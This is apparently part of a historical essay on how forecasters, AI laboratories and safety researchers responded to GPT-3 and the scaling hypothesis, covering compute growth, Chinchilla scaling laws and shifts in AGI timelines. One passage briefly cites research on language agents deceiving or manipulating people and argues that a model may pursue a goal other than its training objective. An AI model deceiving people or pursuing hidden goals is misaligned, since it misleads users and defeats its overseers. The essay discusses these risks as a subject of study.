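Nine months after *Are we in an AI overhang?* was posted, a commenter noted that nobody had announced a project with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed in a reply, calling his post "shrill" and writing that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "measured in months" could cover, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He thought his mistake had been to treat his own reaction to GPT-3, which included changing career, as typical. He still believed that companies could afford vastly larger models, but persuading them to pay was harder than he had expected, which brought him close to Gwern's position.

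The table shows how training compute grew. The figures for the first four models come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 |
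| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Not published | Not published | 2 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

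Even Jones's reduced forecast narrowly failed, since the closest public model, PaLM, used eight times GPT-3's compute. The first model to use more than 100 times GPT-3's compute came more than three years after his post. Grok 4, which has one of the largest published compute estimates, came five years after it. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute of the largest models doubled about every six months on average. GPT-3 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, which came out only 15 months earlier, and no later model made a comparable jump.

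Jones's cost estimates were more accurate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. That implies a price above $430 per petaflop/s-day, which is consistent with Jones's usual figure of $1,000. He was also right about data, as Meta had gathered about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 by 2024. Companies had the means to build much larger models, but they scaled up in several steps over five years.

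### How Chinchilla changed the meaning of "larger"

In 2020 people usually described a model's size by its parameters, and Jones wrote interchangeably of larger models and more expensive ones. The difference became important in March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and found that developers had trained large models on too little text. They concluded that as compute grows, parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate.

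To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run.

*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the earlier advice to a flaw in how Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early stages of training, before their models had finished learning. This favoured large models trained briefly. The new rule of thumb was about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

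Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, with N for parameters, D for tokens and the loss in nats:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that no amount of scale removes. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, so too little data added about four times as much to the loss as too few parameters did. Making GPT-3 100 times larger without adding text would have lowered the loss by less than 0.05. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the fit, and their correction roughly halves the data term, which is still about twice the parameter term.

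The rule also shows how GPT-3's compute could have been better used. If D is 20N, training takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. The same compute would then suit a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would have about 1.6 trillion parameters and need 32 trillion tokens, three times Jones's estimate. His square-root assumption was right, but he started from GPT-3, which was trained on too little data. A model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need 350 trillion tokens and more than 100,000 times its compute.

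In 2020, then, developers could have built better models without any new hardware. *Scaling Language Models* reports that DeepMind had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens of text for Gopher but trained it on only an eighth of them. The full collection was more than DeepMind would later need to train Chinchilla.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but ignores the cost of running the model. A company with many customers may train a smaller model for much longer, because a smaller model costs less for each answer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Developers could therefore deliberately widen Gwern's gap between training and running costs.

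### Google's laboratories after July 2020

When no new model had passed Turing-NLG by 26 October 2020, Gwern took this as a sign that other laboratories were still dismissing scaling. DeepMind began training Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the following month, finished in December, and published nothing about it for a year. The reader who had suspected a secret model in July was therefore too early, but had seen the weakness in Gwern's method, which is that counting published models shows what laboratories were doing a year or more earlier. DeepMind also needed time to prepare the text and software, so some of the work may have been under way when Gwern wrote that DeepMind had no such plans.

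Gopher also eased one of Jones's doubts about hardware. Training it took 2.5 tebibytes of memory, about 160 times what one core of Google's chips could hold. DeepMind spread the model and data across many chips, and *Scaling Language Models* reports that this added only 10% overhead.

Demis Hassabis, whom Gwern had presented as the chief believer in building intelligence piece by piece, co-wrote the paper, but that does not prove he had accepted the strong scaling hypothesis. The paper describes language models as an ingredient of intelligence and reports that scale improved logical and mathematical reasoning less than it improved other skills. DeepMind could have built Gopher as one very large module, which fits the weak hypothesis.

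By May 2022 Gwern thought the industry had changed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* lists Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM among the signs that both of Google's laboratories were now prioritising scaling. In a comment that year under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he wrote that both had moved enormously in that direction, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly, and that he had not really expected otherwise. But in 2020 he had called OpenAI's competitors too hidebound to admit their mistake until it was too late, so his later claim looks like the kind of hindsight he criticised in others.

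His account may have been accurate for the first half of 2020, but as a forecast about DeepMind it proved wrong within about four months. He was right that no company would immediately spend a hundred times as much as OpenAI. Companies may have lacked conviction, but the shortage of chips and the lack of an obvious product would have held them back anyway.

In the 2022 comment he suggested a different obstacle, which was that Google's labs seemed unable to release products and kept losing researchers to start-ups that could. This explanation has held up better. Google had PaLM seven months before ChatGPT appeared, but it didn't open its own chatbot to the public until after ChatGPT's release, and in April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind to catch up.

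## What changed among AI safety researchers

Companies reacted to GPT-3 more slowly than Jones had feared. People who already worried about AI reacted sooner, though mostly by changing their beliefs. In July 2021 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised Gwern's essay in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of work in the field. He called the scaling hypothesis easily the most important hypothesis for forecasting AI, and found it a bit shocking how few people took it seriously. As far as he could tell, its main effect among safety researchers had been to make short timelines even more fashionable, and it had not affected their research very much.

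### Changed forecasts

Some of the earliest figures are in the comments under nostalgebraist's "disappointing paper" post. Kokotajlo wrote that his confidence that developers could keep scaling up language models had risen from perhaps 60% to 90%. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) in less than five years had risen only from about 20% to 30%.

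The first change, from 60% to 90%, raised the odds from 1.5:1 to 9:1, multiplying them by six. The second change multiplied the odds by 1.7. By Bayes' theorem, this factor is how many times more likely someone thinks the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Kokotajlo therefore treated GPT-3 as strong evidence that bigger language models would keep improving, but weak evidence that AI would soon transform the world.

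He added that his gut feeling had changed more than his numerical estimates. Until then, part of him had expected some hidden catch to stop the scaling. He put the chance that scaling up existing architectures would be enough for AGI at only about 10%. If he had to build AGI himself, he wrote, he would try combining GPT-3 with reinforcement learning, perhaps using conversations with millions of people as the source of reward.

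Another commenter raised their probability that current techniques would lead to superintelligence from under 30% to over 60%. They had failed to get GPT-2 to do arithmetic, and were impressed that GPT-3 could do some and that its scores on certain tasks seemed to jump with model size. Some of those jumps were partly due to noise, strict scoring and the large gap in size between OpenAI's two largest models, so part of the commenter's change of mind rested on weak evidence. The commenter also predicted that a model 10 to 100 times bigger would almost certainly be able to use calculus. GPT-4, which was trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, scored 4 out of 5 on an American school exam in advanced calculus.

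In August 2020, Kokotajlo, Ben Pace of LessWrong and someone at Ought, a non-profit that made forecasting software, invited people to post probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive. Four of the answers in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) give an explicit probability that methods close to those of 2020 would be enough to reach it.

| Forecaster | Chance that current methods lead to AGI | Rest of the forecast |
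|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 39% before 2030, with a median in late 2034 |
| Ethan Perez | 25% | Median of 2046 |
| Pace | 20%, revised from 10% | 15% after 2100 or never |
| A forecaster who imagined a "GPT-6" | 5% | 10% after 2100 or never |

Kokotajlo's 30% is compatible with the 10% he gave to scaling alone, because it also covers new combinations of existing techniques. Perez, then a doctoral student in machine learning, got his figure of 1/4 by multiplying three probabilities: 3/4 for a language model with human-level command of language, 2/3 for adding vision to it, and 1/2 for making the result act sensibly in the world. He expected this route to succeed by about 2037 if it worked at all, and spread most of the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the century.

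The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, counts 14 forecasts. When these were combined and weighted by readers' votes, the median was June 2047, but the most likely date was November 2033. These dates are far apart because several people gave current methods a modest chance of quick success and otherwise expected a long wait for new ideas.

Other forecasters gave GPT-3 much less weight. One made a prediction after reading a *Vox* article about it, but relied mainly on the age of the field, using the rule that anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research was 64 years old, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so the chance of AGI within t years would be t/(64 + t). That reaches 25% after 21 years and 50% after 64, in 2084. Tim Dettmers, a specialist in running large models efficiently, thought human-level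 AI was physically impossible on ordinary computers because chips were nearing limits set by atoms, heat and the speed of light. Another participant thought many people had revised their views too much because of GPT-3.

The sharpest disagreement was between Kokotajlo and a forecaster called SDM, who put only 5% on AGI before 2030. GPT-3 had impressed SDM, who could imagine a successor answering prompts almost as well as a person. But SDM regarded long-term planning and the discovery of new kinds of action as separate breakthroughs, and took Gwern to mean that a GPT would supply only background knowledge to some future AGI. A reader used the average of their probabilities, 22%, to work out a fair bet. SDM would pay $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not, so each would expect to gain $17. Kokotajlo objected that if he won, he would either not be alive to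 collect the money or need it much less.

The thread collected the views of volunteers on one website at one time, and most of them did not record what they had believed before GPT-3. They also used different definitions of AGI. Their combined forecast gave about a 30% chance by 2036, while Holden Karnofsky, a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance by that date. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* found just two people who revised their forecasts in the comments, in different directions. Pace doubled his probability for current work, while Perez raised his probability of no AGI before 2100 from 5% to 15%.

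Some participants later revisited their forecasts. After a year, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2030 but lowered his probability for the years up to 2025, because he had learned how hard it is to increase computing power quickly. One forecaster, who had originally put only 21% on AGI before 2100, reported in March 2022 that somebody had talked to them for many hours about the scaling hypothesis and that they could now see a path to AGI by 2040. Shah moved his median earlier, to about 2045, but then noticed that it had been around 2040 in 2019, so he still expected transformative AI later than he had before GPT-3.

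### Why Ajeya Cotra's timelines shortened

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra explains much more fully what changed her mind. She worked at Open Philanthropy and had published a long forecast in September 2020, when she gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2050. By August 2022 she had raised the chance by 2036 to 35%, roughly tripling the odds, and moved her median to 2040.

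Continued scaling was only a small part of the reason. In 2020 she had already put an 80% probability on existing techniques producing transformative AI if somebody applied a large but not astronomical amount of compute, so two more years of progress without stalling raised her confidence only modestly. Lowering her threshold for transformative AI mattered more. She had assumed that a transformative system would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly produce better ones. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

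Cotra suspected that the people around her had influenced her judgement. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have thought them too short. Most of her social circle already believed intuitively in short timelines. She also saw a bias in the other direction, since a large revision could make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. Her account supports Shah's remark about fashion, and it is a reason not to count every shortened forecast in this community as an independent judgement of the evidence.

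### Changed work

Looking back on his overhang post, Jones wrote that he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety. Shah knew three or four researchers who had changed topics because of the scaling hypothesis. Both counted only people they knew, so the true number was probably higher, but neither account fits a mass change of career in the first year.

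Research on making language models safe had also begun before GPT-3. In 2017 Amodei's safety researchers at OpenAI and colleagues at DeepMind used human preferences to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Amodei then wanted to try the method on something less like a toy, and in 2019 he told a journalist that he was looking for a language model that people could talk to and give feedback on. OpenAI's first GPT was too limited for this, so the safety project gave the company one of its reasons to build larger language models. OpenAI published its first experiments on training GPT-2 with human preferences in September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper.

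After GPT-3 this line of work became much more common. In March 2021 Cotra proposed a research programme on "narrowly superhuman" models, which may contain more information about a subject than their users have. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of medical text, for example, but did not reliably give good medical advice, and she wanted researchers to find out how non-experts could train such a model to use that information. That month Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind published *Alignment of Language Agents*, on how systems that only produce text could still deceive or manipulate people. In September Dan Hendrycks and colleagues opened *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by pointing to how fast models were growing and gaining new abilities.

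Some researchers began to study how safety methods change with scale. In December 2021 Amanda Askell, Jones and other colleagues at Anthropic, the company Amodei had co-founded that year, compared ways of training models of different sizes to be helpful, honest and harmless. Learning from people's rankings of several answers worked better than imitating good answers, and often improved faster as models grew. Chris Olah, who had studied the inner workings of image networks at OpenAI, led a team at Anthropic that studied those of transformers.

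In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. This result gave companies a commercial reason to use a technique that safety researchers had developed, and showed that a change in training could matter more than size for following instructions.

By then Shah's judgement that scaling had hardly affected research was out of date, but it was reasonable when he made it, because much of this work appeared later. In a comment under his summary in the Alignment Newsletter, he had also suggested a consequence for theory: training data matter much more than the training objective. He reasoned that if cheap, abundant data make models powerful, any safe system that can compete must also learn from such data. Choosing an objective, such as predicting the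 next word, fixes perhaps tens of bits of information about the final model, while the dataset supplies millions. Several objectives should therefore lead to similar models, and a model may not be trying to achieve the one its developers chose. A future GPT, for instance, would not necessarily manipulate people into writing more predictably.

One reader replied that some objectives might make a safe model much more likely, just as some programming languages make a given program much easier to write, even though any general-purpose language can express it. Shah agreed that his argument did not rule this out. Another reader thought the conclusion should be more worrying, because if a model is not pursuing its training objective, nobody knows what goal it has, or whether it has one.

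Some people also doubted that safety researchers should focus on whichever systems were currently successful. A commenter under Jones's post imagined a small safety organisation in 2010 that worked only on scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs, and compared it with the mostly theoretical Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Early practical results might have attracted talent and money, which the organisation could have redirected when deep learning began to outperform other methods. Or it might have become a laughing stock by 2015, too committed to an obsolete approach to change direction. Betting on current designs looked better after 2020, because GPT-3's successors kept the same basic design.

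### EleutherAI, r/mlscaling and Anthropic

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black, wanted to make a free equivalent of GPT-3. Leahy first suggested giving OpenAI some competition, half as a joke, when he shared a Google paper on a huge translation model. The group assembled the Pile, a public collection of 825 gibibytes of text. By February 2022 it had released models with up to 20 billion parameters, but it never matched GPT-3, which had nearly nine times as many.

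Leahy believed that advanced AI was dangerous, yet he defended giving models away. He argued that rich organisations could already copy GPT-3, while safety researchers outside the companies had no large model whose weights they could examine. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used one of the released models, GPT-J, to study how networks store facts, and Collin Burns and colleagues used it to look for signs that a model internally represents a statement as true. But releasing models freely also helped anyone who wanted to build products or larger models. Leahy later co-founded a safety company, Conjecture, and campaigned against building superintelligent AI.

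Gwern started r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for research on large models, in late 2020. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* first appeared there as a quick post for GPT-3's second anniversary. The forum made new results easier to follow in one place, but it had no research programme, and it was as open to people who wanted to build larger models as to people who feared them.

Anthropic grew directly out of the scaling results. Its founders included Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two authors on OpenAI's scaling-law paper, and Brown and Mann, the first two on its GPT-3 paper. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), some of the founders had noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter and that the compute going into the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 they made the idea precise with scaling laws, which were part of their justification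 for training GPT-3.

In a16z's *Improving AI*, an interview by a venture-capital firm, Amodei says GPT-2 gave him his confidence in scaling. In a recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, one remembers that working on GPT-2, then scaling laws and then GPT-3 brought the group together. Another recalls Amodei explaining his "big blob of compute" and comparing parameter counts with the number of neurons in the brain. They held these ideas before Gwern wrote his essay, so they cannot have got them from it.

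*Core views on AI safety* also explains why a company worried about AI would build powerful models. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so Anthropic's researchers need such systems to study. This reasoning uses the scaling hypothesis twice, to argue that dangerous AI may come soon and that small models are poor substitutes for large ones in research. But each such company is also another competitor. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

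### Did the essays encourage a race?

Some readers worried about publicity from the start. Under Jones's post, one doubted that Gwern's comment on Google, DeepMind and OpenAI should get much attention, because it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with OpenAI. This reader thought OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group. Someone replied that any technology executive could see a competitor's new product and ask why their own company lacked one, and that OpenAI's API was a much louder announcement than anything on LessWrong. The reader who had compared Google with slow-moving carmakers answered that a company can have that thought long before it acts on it.

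In August 2020, LessWrong users in another discussion debated whether OpenAI was accidentally increasing the risk of an AI catastrophe. One participant argued that larger models were coming anyway, because they worked better and hardware was getting cheaper. In this participant's view, OpenAI might bring them forward by a few years at most, and spending heavily early would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Gwern replied that a few years could decide who built AGI first, especially for people who expected it soon.

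His rough formula was that an organisation will attempt this kind of research only if its resources multiplied by its fanaticism exceed some threshold. (A reader noticed that he had written the inequality backwards.) When computing is expensive, only a rich and very convinced organisation will try, but as computing gets cheaper, an organisation needs less conviction.

Gwern's own argument made publicity look risky, because if Google had the money and lacked only conviction, an essay could supply it. The essay could do little harm if Google was going to build large models anyway. DeepMind started training Gopher about three months after this exchange, which favours the view that Google would have gone ahead regardless. There is no public evidence that anyone at DeepMind acted because of LessWrong, and OpenAI's own papers already contained the loss curves and training figures that a rival needed.

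The August discussion also covered OpenAI's effect on people. GPT-3 was exciting enough to draw students into building more powerful AI without much thought for safety. But machine-learning researchers may pick up their opinions about AI's dangers from the people they have lunch with, so worried employees could influence their colleagues. One participant noted that judging an organisation requires considering what would happen without it, since its staff might do the same work elsewhere. Within months, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and went on to train large models at Anthropic.

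*Just pivot to AI the secret is out*, a LessWrong post written after ChatGPT, goes further, arguing that the scaling hypothesis had remained a kind of secret even though the proof was public, and that it had been very unethical to do anything that risked convincing more people of it. The writer thought there was little secrecy left to protect once ChatGPT had set off an arms race, and so dropped a rule against working on AI at all, but still opposed work on more powerful models at the leading laboratories.

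The post's own evidence weakens its case against the essays. According to the post, it was ChatGPT that convinced Meta's AI researchers, two and a half years after GPT-3. If so, public arguments for scaling had failed to persuade one of the few companies rich enough to act on them. Meta had trained a model of GPT-3's size by May 2022, so its researchers could copy the method without accepting the theory.

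### How much influence did the essays have?

Gwern's writing clearly influenced a few people, including Jones, and Shah called the essay the best public account of the hypothesis he knew of. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, a reader who had seen Gwern's glowing review but not the paper admitted expecting GPT-3 to beat the best systems on SuperGLUE from examples alone. GPT-3 had scored far below them. This reader had relied on the review instead of the evidence, and so had overestimated the model.

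The essays' influence is hard to separate from that of GPT-3 itself, because they appeared within days of each other. Kokotajlo and the commenter who passed 60% attributed their updates to the results in OpenAI's paper. People inside the laboratories had better evidence than any essay could give them. A later commenter under Jones's post reported that many engineers who trained models with more than 10 billion parameters expected AGI in five to ten years. *The Scaling Era* (2025), an oral history by Dwarkesh Patel and Gavin Leech, starts in 2019, the year of GPT-2 and a year before Gwern's essay.

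Money also shaped what safety researchers could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes Open Philanthropy as having $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had supported AI safety work for years. Cotra wrote in 2022 that her shorter timelines should in theory shift spending towards AI risk, but that Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more and lacked the capacity to find and assess suitable grants.

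ChatGPT convinced people whom extrapolation had not, including some who had done the extrapolation themselves. *Updating my AI timelines* describes how its writer built a model that forecast human-level language models by 2030, but did not quite trust it until using language models, including ChatGPT. The writer did not think the newest model had major new abilities, and attributed the update to their own earlier ignorance.

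The field's largest measured growth also came after ChatGPT. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them in technical research. By 2025, he estimated the total at about 1,100, including 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 100.
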